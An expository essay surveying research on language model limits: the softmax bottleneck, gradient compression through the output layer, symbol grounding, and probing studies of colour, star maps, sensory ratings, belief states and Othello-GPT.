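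In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), Zhilin Yang and colleagues called this the softmax bottleneck. Softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. They showed that if the true table for a language has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful the layers below are. They also proposed that natural language has a high rank.

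*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives a more realistic example using related words. The output weights for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, with king + woman equal to queen + man. The scores must then obey the same equation, so the probability of "king" times that of "woman" must equal the probability of "queen" times that of "man". Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "king" or "woman". The model can't give each of them 50%, because that would leave no probability for "queen" and "man", and the two products would differ. The most it can give both words is 25% each. Chang and McCallum, in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, found that such cases arise regardless of the size of the model or its training data, because one hidden state cannot be close to several words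 without also being close to the words between them.

### How much this matters for predictions

The weather example depends on having only one dimension. In general, a token can never be the top choice if its weights lie inside the shape that the other tokens' weights enclose, as 0 lies between −1 and 1. Points scattered through hundreds of dimensions are rarely enclosed. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked 7 language models and 143 translation models. Only 13 of the translation models, and none of the language models, had tokens that could never be the top choice. Nearly all of these tokens were rare or garbled strings that hardly matter.

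In theory, a hidden state with only two dimensions can make any token the most likely one. If the tokens' weight vectors lie on a circle, pointing the hidden state at one of them makes that token the top choice, and lengthening the hidden state raises its probability as far as necessary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that any width of two or more can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired accuracy. The proof has little bearing on practical models, because neighbours on a circle of 100,000 tokens would be so close together that their scores would have to run into the billions before the model could separate them.

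*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens at once. The remaining errors fall on unlikely tokens, which a model seldom writes.

A toy network in *neural networks learn bloom filters* suggests how a narrow state could manage this. It had to give equal probability to a small set of tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. It learned to assign each token a random-looking set of positions in its hidden layer, which acted like switches. To select several tokens, it turned on all of their switches, and a token received a high score only if all of its own switches were on. If there were 1,000 switches and each token had 20, ten chosen tokens would turn on at most 200. The chance that another token had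 all 20 of its switches among them would be about one in 100 trillion, so mistakes would be rare even with 100,000 tokens. There is no evidence that large language models use this method, but it makes their accuracy less surprising.

The bottleneck does seem to harm small models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, studied the Pythia family, whose developers published many versions saved during training. Models with up to 410 million parameters stopped improving late in training and then got worse. One with 160 million parameters fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on a set of science questions. As performance declined, a few directions in the output matrix abruptly came to dominate the rest.

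To test the output layer separately, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models and gave them new output layers of restricted rank. Predictions got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also estimated that one or two thousand dimensions would halve the error in approximating the statistics of real text, but that making the error negligible would take 10,000 to 15,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions therefore probably can't represent the full table for a language, as Yang and colleagues expected, but what it misses seems to matter little for prediction.

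### A bottleneck for the training signal

The output layer might still do harm during training, when information flows backward through it. After each prediction, the training algorithm works out how every token's score should change. The score of the token that came next should go up, and every other token's score should go down in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. The output matrix compresses these 100,000 corrections into 4,096 numbers before they reach the layers below.

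Godey and Artzi measured this signal in five families of models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and report that 95 to 99% of its size is lost. Most of the signal does not get through, but more remains than these percentages suggest, because they measure the length of the lost part of a vector. The lost part is at a right angle to the part that remains, so by Pythagoras's theorem a 95% loss leaves 31% of the original length, and a 99% loss leaves 14%.

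They then trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters, each on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same layers and a width of 4,096, but the ranks of their output layers ranged from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the final performance of the lowest-rank model after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast. The effect shrank at higher ranks, but going from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average score on a set of standard tests by 0.55 points. Both ranks are well above the threshold of 1,000 for models that had already finished training, so the output layer may matter more while a model is learning than afterwards.

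Their second experiment used an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Copying the previous symbol is a perfect strategy, and a transformer can represent it. But a model of width 576 had more trouble learning it as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts that the compression is real but disputes that it does harm. He makes three main objections:

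- The corrections that fail to reach the lower layers still train the output matrix itself. When he removed them from that part of training as well, the model became much worse.
- An output layer of lower rank also restricts what the model can predict, so the comparison of eight models mixes two effects. Murugan separated them in a small model by halving the rank of the training signal while leaving the predictions alone. This raised the prediction error by 0.06. Halving the rank of the whole output layer raised it by 0.18.
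- A text that repeats one symbol 64 times is really a single example. With the largest vocabulary, the model in the artificial language saw only about five texts per symbol, so it may have failed for lack of data.

The second objection seems to me to explain the eight models best, but Murugan's own model had only 2.3 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as theirs.

 Nobody has yet repeated his separation of the two effects at a realistic scale.

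A later paper by Godey and Artzi (2026), *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave the training signal a second route. It added a component that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text and copying the token there. About 60% of the tokens in a common training collection have already appeared within the previous 4,000 or so. The signal through this component has one number per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary entry, so less of it is lost. Models with 1.7 billion parameters and ordinary attention reached the same level in training 1.25 times as fast. Their predictions also improved for tokens they did not copy.

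Two further tests fit their explanation. When they stopped the training signal from passing through the new component to the layers below, most of the benefit disappeared. Byte-level models, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than their width, gained nothing from the component. Neither test is decisive, because blocking the signal also prevents the lower layers from learning to support copying, which would reduce the benefit even if their explanation were wrong, and copying single bytes may just be less useful than copying whole tokens. The new models also learned the repeated-symbol language at every vocabulary size, but a built-in copying mechanism nearly solves that task by itself.

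Murugan proposes a test: leave a model's predictions unchanged, add a route for the missing corrections, and see whether training improves. The copying component doesn't qualify as such a test because it also changes the predictions. The dispute is about how quickly and how well models learn from a given amount of text. If Godey and Artzi are right, today's models could learn more from the same text with a better output layer, without any change to the language they read.

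## How much of the world can be learned from text alone?

Even with a perfect output layer, a model trained on text could learn only what the text reveals. This raises the philosophical question of whether words can mean anything to a system trained only on text. A more practical question is how much such a system can work out about the things words describe, such as which colours look alike. The answers can differ, because a system might give the correct position of every star even if philosophers denied that it knew what a star was.

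### Signs that lead only to other signs

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how a system's symbols could have their own meaning rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). His example was someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. As the blogger jacktlab explains in *Three limits on understanding language*, this person could learn that the sign for "dog" tends to appear near the signs for "furry" and "tail", but not that it refers to dogs. Instructions for interpreting the dictionary wouldn't help, because they would be in Chinese too.

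Harnad's proposed solution to the problem, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), was to ground a basic set of symbols in sensory representations and build the rest of the language by combining them. On this view, only some words have to be learned through contact with the world. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight, for example, can learn "zebra" from a description.

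In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. An octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. It learns to use their words correctly, but it has never seen anything on land. If it had to pick out a coconut from other objects, knowing which words go with "coconut" wouldn't help, because it has never seen the things those words stand for either.

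The octopus test assumes that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject that assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to either. People would also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass or one larger than a house, because a stamp is defined by its role. Someone buys it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill think a word's meaning lies largely in such relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations.

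They concede that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O and still mean something by the word "water". On this view, reference is one part of meaning, and it matters for some words and not for others. This is persuasive for "justice" but less so for "coconut" or "red", where appearance is a large part of what people know.

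Other philosophers accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker has to establish it. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as the prevailing view in the philosophy of language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models trained on a community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. That could determine what "coconut" refers to when a model writes it, though it wouldn't help the octopus recognize and find a coconut.

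Harnad's problem originally concerned systems that manipulate explicit symbols, and he hoped neural networks would be part of the solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the same problem arises for the vectors inside a language model. They answer that an internal state can be about something in the world if training has given it the function of tracking that thing, for example when human raters reward a model for getting facts right. The model wouldn't need a camera or a body for this.

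*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disagrees with all of these replies. It argues that words mean something only if the right kind of intention lies behind them, and that models cannot have such intentions. It applies this even to the word "and", which refers to nothing and seems to be completely defined by its role in logic. If this is correct, nothing researchers discover about a model's knowledge of the world would settle whether its words have meaning.

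In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's suggestion that researchers look inside models to check whether their representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. This check requires knowing how much text could reveal in principle, and then how much of that models recover.

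### When an expression changes its value

Bender and Koller also imagined a system that tries to learn what computer programs do from their source code alone. One objection was that programmers write tests into their code. A line such as "assert x == 3" requires x to equal 3 at that point. Since programmers mostly write tests that pass, the line is a clue to what the code before it does. Ordinary text contains similar clues, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which shows that two descriptions refer to the same animal.

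Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a perfect learner could learn from such assertions. They gave it more help than any real text would. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and ask whether the expressions have the same value there. It must then represent each expression so that a separate program, which cannot ask questions, can tell from the representations whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

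Whether this is possible depends on a property of the language called strong transparency, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can appear. Simple arithmetic is transparent, since 2 + 6 is always 8. For transparent languages the learner always succeeds, and the method is simple:

1. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order.
2. It asks of each string whether it has the same value as the expression.
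3. It uses the position of the first match as the representation.

If the first match for "2 + 6" is the ninth string, then "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" both get the number 9. Two expressions are equal exactly when they have the same number.

This way of recovering meaning stops working when context can change the value of an expression, as happens with variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number M. Every program in them checks whether some number n is less than M. The learner doesn't know M, which may be infinite. Suppose it asks about values of n up to 1,000 and finds that all of them are less than M. M could be 1,001 or infinite. The learner gets the same answers in both cases, so it builds the same representations, but 5,000 is less than M only if M is infinite. If the learner asks more questions, the same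 problem occurs at a larger n. No procedure that stops after finitely many questions works for every M, and in that sense recovering the meaning is uncomputable.

The proof is correct, but the limit is milder than it seems because it applies to a learner that has to be perfect for numbers of any size. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The difficulty also isn't specific to text. A person who ran the programs and watched the results could not tell 1,001 from infinity either, unless they tried a larger n or could look M up. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder because a sentence's meaning can also depend on circumstances outside the text.

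An older theorem has a similar weakness. In 1967 Mark Gold showed that a learner who sees only valid sentences cannot in general be sure of settling on the right grammar. Children learn languages anyway. As jacktlab points out, they get feedback when communication fails, and they are probably inclined to consider only the kinds of languages people speak. Both theorems concern learners that must be able to learn any language in a very large class. A learner that favours likely languages can do better in practice, though it will sometimes be wrong.

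### What a single utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, allow for mistakes and ask how often a listener could guess what a speaker meant. They use M for the meaning the speaker intends and U for the utterance. C is the context, which covers everything else, including who is speaking, what is in view and what came earlier in the conversation. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains on average after someone has received the utterance, measured in bits. It has two parts:

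H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and I(M;C|U) is the uncertainty that the context would remove. The equation is true by definition, because I(M;C|U) is the difference between the other two terms. People usually understand each other, which suggests that H(M|U,C) is small. If so, the context would have resolved most of the uncertainty that an isolated utterance leaves.

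Suppose a speaker has eight colleagues, four women and four men, and talks about each of them equally often. Before she speaks, a listener has log₂(8) = 3 bits of uncertainty about whom she means. If she says "he", four men remain possible, which leaves 2 bits. If the listener can also see which man she is looking at, H(M|U,C), the uncertainty about her meaning given the utterance and the context, is 0, so the context provides 2 bits of information. Someone who has only the word "he" will guess right 25% of the time.

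Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Let p be the probability that a guess is right and N the number of possible meanings. Imagine that after the guess, someone tells the listener the truth in two steps. They first say whether the guess was right, which takes at most H₂(p) bits on average, where H₂(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the guess was wrong, they then say which of the other N − 1 meanings was correct, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Together the two steps remove all the listener's uncertainty, so they must supply at least as many bits as were missing:

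H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

Solving for the p outside H₂ gives the bound:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(N − 1)

Because p appears on both sides of the inequality, the largest value that satisfies it has to be found by trial and error or by computer. With eight colleagues and 2 bits of uncertainty, that value is about 0.63. The first step then contributes 0.95 bits and the second 0.37 × 2.81 ≈ 1.05, for a total of 2.

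The bound allows a success rate of 63%, although the best possible guess is right only 25% of the time. The gap arises because the inequality uses the amount of uncertainty but not how the probability is spread across the colleagues. There would also be 2 bits of uncertainty if one colleague were the right answer 63% of the time and the other seven shared the remaining 37% equally. Guessing the most likely colleague would then succeed 63% of the time, and the bound has to hold for that case as well. The true limit in a particular case may therefore be far below the bound.

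This limit also applies to hidden states, because a model computes them from the utterance and cannot recover what the utterance leaves out. If Z is any representation of the utterance U, then H(M|Z), the uncertainty that remains about the meaning M, is at least as large as H(M|U). This holds whether Z is a single word or a vector of a million continuous numbers, even if the model trained on unlimited text. Cheng and Cotterell extend the result to meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, by considering how often a guess falls within a set distance of the truth.

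However, the bound limits only what one utterance reveals without its context, while the paper's title suggests something broader. A person who found the word "he" on a slip of paper would face the same limit. Language models normally also read the preceding text, which is part of C. Many sentences together can also establish what none of them establishes alone. Piantadosi and Hill mention a comparable result from physics, where researchers could sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one changing quantity. They see text as a similar record of thought.

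The bound also doesn't cover how a listener learns which meanings go with which words. In Cheng and Cotterell's experiments, the probes learned this from examples labelled with the correct meaning, and the octopus has no such examples.

### Testing the ceiling

Experiments can show how close models come to the limit set by the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell first made up six small languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Some utterances always meant the same thing. The rest worked like a code with the context as the key, so that utterance 11 stood for meaning 3 in context 2 and meaning 4 in context 3. A small network that saw only the utterances guessed more meanings correctly as utterances with fixed meanings became more common, but its accuracy always stayed below the limit. The same was true for eight languages whose meanings were points in a square.

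The researchers then studied Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can tell who is meant. After a shared dinner, for example, someone might ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" The researchers drew 50,000 lines from a collection of about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked their pronoun. They trained probes on hidden states from six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better, and the calculated ceiling was about 93%.

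The rule's score implies that "I" was correct for roughly a quarter of the dropped pronouns. Since the models barely improved on it, the other words in a short subtitle probably give little information about who is meant. The ceiling seems less secure, because Cheng and Cotterell appear to have calculated it from the pronoun slot alone, with twelve possible pronouns or a gap. The rest of the line could in principle lift a model above it. The models also processed each line in isolation, and a model given the preceding dialogue might do much better.

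To test colour, researchers used records of a game in which one player sees three coloured squares and describes one so that a partner can pick it out. "Darkish red" is enough to choose among three squares but fits many dark reds. Using 38,975 successful rounds, the researchers trained probes to predict the colour's coordinates from the description alone. Each coordinate ran from 0 to 1, and a guess counted as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and all six models scored below it.

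### Colour, from names and from codes

Researchers can test what a whole body of text reveals about colour because they have a good standard of comparison in CIELAB. This system gives each colour three coordinates so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Researchers can then check whether colours that look alike are also close together inside a model.

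In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text had recovered important parts of this arrangement. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then found that a few examples connecting words to the things they describe were enough for language models to align their own structure with the real one. Piantadosi and Hill take this as a sign that the models already had the right relations and lacked only the connection to the world. Similarly, someone with an accurate map but no compass can orient it by identifying a few landmarks.

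Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much of this structure there is. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave hex colour codes such as #9B081A to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They mapped the hidden states for different colours in two dimensions, preserving the distances between them as well as possible. For Llama-3-8B, the map from the best layer was a circle that closely resembled the human colour wheel. The match with human judgements was strongest in the early to middle layers and weakened later. They also found an arc for musical pitch, a noisier arrangement for tastes, and a map of emotions that stayed comparatively stable through the later layers.

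*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tests how well similarities between models' hidden states for colour names match the similarities people perceive between the colours. The names, all given by people, include 8,521 mostly plain descriptions in ten languages and 21,364 more fanciful ones in six. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters mostly scored between 0 and 0.2. Their scores peaked in the first few layers and fell by about 80% by the last. Hidden-state similarities matched much better between languages, scoring 0.56 to 0.71 at the input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn how languages describe colour more than how colours look.

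The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they gave the models different inputs. A code like #9B081A specifies the amounts of red, green and blue, using two characters for each. A model that can read the code already has the colour's coordinates and could construct a colour wheel from them without learning anything from colour words. The circle is therefore weak evidence about what text teaches a model about appearance. The names, however, often reveal little even to a person. "Garden's darkest night" suggests a dark colour, but "sand love" could be almost any colour.

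Loyola and colleagues split their plain English descriptions by whether they contained a basic colour word. Those that did, such as "bright red", reached peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for those that didn't, such as "dull teal". Models may understand common colour words better, but some of their apparent knowledge of colour may come only from shared tokens. "Bright red" and "dark red" share a token, so their representations start out similar, and the colours also look similar. In three of the five models, the score for descriptions with basic words peaked at layer 0, which is only the lookup table.

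A low score doesn't mean that the information is missing, since a hidden state represents many things besides colour. A probe could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled descriptions, and might have succeeded largely by learning which words name warm colours. The researchers also report that layers with higher scores did better on colour tasks, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant, and about 5% would be expected to be significant by chance.

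On balance, the evidence suggests that models learn some of the similarities between colour words, but it doesn't show that they learn the full colour wheel from names. All the models in both studies were small by current standards.

### A map of the night sky

Star positions are a more favourable case, because astronomers have written a lot about where things are in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, studied 188 objects in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations and 15 others such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "on star maps X lies beside", and recorded the hidden state at the end.

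To find out whether these states contained a map, they reduced each state to eight numbers, one for each of the eight directions in which the states varied most. They then trained a linear probe to convert those numbers into a position on a sphere, and tested it on each object after training it on the other 187. In six of the seven models, the best layers accounted for 65 to 85% of the variation in position, and the median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. A random guess would typically miss by 90 degrees. The errors are still large, since a constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

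The left-out test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because when the probe has to place Betelgeuse, it has already learned the position of Orion, its constellation. But separate associations wouldn't automatically form a sphere, and the researchers checked for that shape. A flat star chart has an edge where the sky is cut open, so neighbouring stars can end up on opposite sides of the page. The distances inside the models showed no sign of such a cut. The researchers also found no consistent sign that the models placed stars according to their real distance from Earth, so the models had apparently learned from text how the sky looks from here.

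The map depended on what the models were doing. With general prompts such as "X was first observed by", it almost disappeared from the eight main directions. Models can also store star positions in other ways. The map was hard to find in gpt-oss-120b, unlike in the other six models, yet when asked directly for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions. Failing to find a map inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The models' answers were also far more accurate than the maps the probes recovered.

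### How things feel, smell and taste

Smells don't have published coordinates as places do, so if text conveys sensory experience, it must do so more indirectly, through how people use words. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) asked native Mandarin speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly they experience 3,000 words through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body.

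They then tried to predict the ratings from word embeddings, which are vectors that summarise the company each word keeps in text. These are much simpler than a language model, with one fixed vector per word. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because a modern model might have trained on images or have seen similar ratings before. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the 2,859 words that had vectors, predicted the rest, and repeated this until every word had a prediction. The following ratings for two of the words show how it did:

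| | "Breakfast", people | "Breakfast", predicted | "Longing", people | "Longing", predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 3.60 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 2.10 |
| Taste | 4.50 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Smell | 3.90 | 2.31 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Touch | 2.70 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Inside the body | 2.95 | 2.37 | 4.15 | 3.61 |
| Mouth and throat | 3.80 | 2.58 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Across all eleven scales, predictions and ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. All eleven correlations were well above those the researchers got by shuffling the ratings. The correlation was highest for vision, at 0.78, and lowest for taste, at 0.39. Taste scored low partly because more than 80% of the words have almost no connection to it, so there is little to rank. People also find tastes and smells hard to describe, so text probably contains less about them.

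Human ratings are noisy. The new ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with those from an earlier Chinese study that used the same eleven scales, the same as the average for the predictions. The match is partly luck, because the comparison between the two studies covers a smaller set of words, all nouns. Still, simple statistics of word use seem to predict how people rate words about as well as another group of people does.

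These ratings describe only how strongly people associate a word with a sense, so a system could learn that breakfast involves a lot of taste without knowing how anything tastes. The probe also used thousands of human ratings to learn which patterns in the vectors go with taste, just as the star probe used known coordinates to learn how to orient its map. The arrangement of the vectors came from text, but people supplied its connection to the world. Piantadosi and Hill consider the arrangement a large part of meaning already, while Bender and Koller think the connection is the part that matters.

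### What images add

Models trained on text share some structure with models trained on images alone. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and the matching pictures to an image model, and checked whether the two kinds of model treated the same items as similar. The overlap grew when they prompted the largest Qwen3 model to imagine seeing the scene and let it write 128 tokens. A prompt about hearing instead made it more similar to a model trained on sounds.

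One caption was just "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a rice dish. Without the instruction to see, the language model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the captions it treated as most similar included one about a lizard from Sri Lanka. With the instruction, it described rice, omelette and sauce, and the most similar captions were about other foods. The overlap shrank when the researchers removed sensory words from the model's text or added random visual words to the captions, so the gain came from details that suited the scene. The instruction to imagine seeing also slightly improved a 14-billion-parameter model's score, from 64.8% to 67.1%, when it had to answer questions about pictures from captions alone.

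Text-only models can therefore learn more about appearances than their default outputs show, but what they learn has gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such models matched human ratings of words closely on abstract qualities but less closely on sensory and motor ones. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which training on images as well as text brought models closer to human judgements. Pictures should help most with how things look, which is also where text already does best. They offer little direct evidence about taste and smell, where the predictions from Chinese word embeddings were weakest.

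Training on images also doesn't necessarily change how a model organises words. Loyola and colleagues' colour study included one vision-language model, PaliGemma2-3B, in which agreement between languages fell from 0.56 to 0.34 across the layers. It fell similarly, from 0.60 to 0.30, in a text-only Gemma model of about the same size.

Training on images also doesn't let a model see the situation someone is talking about. Three of the six models in Cheng and Cotterell's experiments had trained on images, but they were not clearly better at guessing dropped pronouns, because they still received only the subtitles. Seeing the scene would supply part of the missing context and raise the ceiling on accuracy. For example, a camera in the office could show a model which of the four men the speaker was looking at, which it could not learn from pictures of other offices.

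## Does predicting human text confine a model to human thinking?

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, but leaves largely open how the model makes those predictions. So it does not follow from the training target that the model has to think as those people do, or that it can at best become as capable as they are. These are separate claims, since a system could be far more capable than humans and still work in much the same way, or work quite differently without being any more capable.

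### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea that predicting human text limits a model to human ability. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that has read only "8,633" has to factor it to predict what comes next, and as the primes get larger, factoring becomes far harder than multiplying.

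His other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting that section means predicting the outcome. A writer may spend hours on a verse that a model has to predict as it goes. To predict a person's mistakes, an observer may need to understand that person better than they understand themselves. A model that predicts careless writing doesn't have to be careless itself, just as an actress doesn't have to be careless to play a careless character.

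Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if models ended up thinking like humans.

The training objective doesn't impose a human ceiling. Even one text that is harder to predict than to write is enough to show that better-than-human abilities could lower the penalty. But this doesn't establish what any particular model will learn.

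One commenter objected that a predictor has limited resources too, and has to use them where they help most. Factoring huge numbers would improve predictions on only a few rare pages. Random slips may not be worth predicting, and copying the process that led to a systematic error may be the most efficient way to predict it. Limited resources could therefore make a model either more or less like humans.

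Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, made a related point with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move before choosing their own. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult. We therefore can't infer much about a system's abilities from the difficulty of a perfect score when the system is far from achieving one.

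Christiano agreed that models would eventually become much smarter than humans if they kept getting better at prediction. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a human would say, or by producing the reasoning a human would write. For example, someone could ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to continue a text in which a person reasons about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He thought each method was better in some ways, and that copying human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable tasks.

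This seems to be the weak point in Yudkowsky's conclusion. A perfect predictor would need human reasoning steps very little, but an imperfect one might rely on them heavily. How closely a model's thinking resembles human thinking is still an empirical question.

### Keeping track of something hidden

Yudkowsky's argument also relies on a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that cause it. Researchers can test this on artificial data, where they know the process exactly.

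*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produce a symbol at each move. The simplest example produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer sees the symbols but not which of the three steps comes next.

At first, each step is equally likely. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The "1" step always produces a 1, and the random step does so half the time, so the first explanation is twice as likely as the second. If it was the "1" step, the random step comes next, and otherwise the "0" step does. The observer should now give these probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Repeating the calculation gives the following beliefs:

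| Symbols so far | "0" step is next | "1" step is next | Random step is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 33% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

After "10" and after "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that symbol is 1, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the sequence that began "01", and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the sequence that began "10". An observer who remembered only the probabilities for the next symbol would soon make worse predictions. The three probabilities in the middle of each row are called a belief state, and they contain all the information that past symbols give about future ones.

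Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on more complicated processes and checked whether the hidden states contained these probabilities. For one process with three states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear probe found the same pattern in the model's final hidden states, even for sequences not used to fit the probe. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the pattern disappeared.

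Another process produced two random bits and then a third that showed whether they differed. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the model's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The model had kept distinctions that would matter only for later predictions. However, these processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and the researchers did not test whether the models used the beliefs they represented.

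Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. While a Gemma model wrote ordinary text, he added one of eight vectors, arranged in a ring, to its hidden states. At each token, he kept the same vector with 95% probability and otherwise switched to a neighbouring one. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these texts.

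A probe on the new model identified the current vector 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. Much of this came from recognising traces in the wording, since a control model trained on texts where the vector jumped at random reached 52%. The arrangement of the eight settings inside the model was a clearer result. Although the texts never mentioned a ring, the true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to order the settings around one. In the control models, the true order did not stand out.

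### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A record of the game lists only the square where each disc was placed, so a reader has to work through the moves to know which colour is on a square now.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

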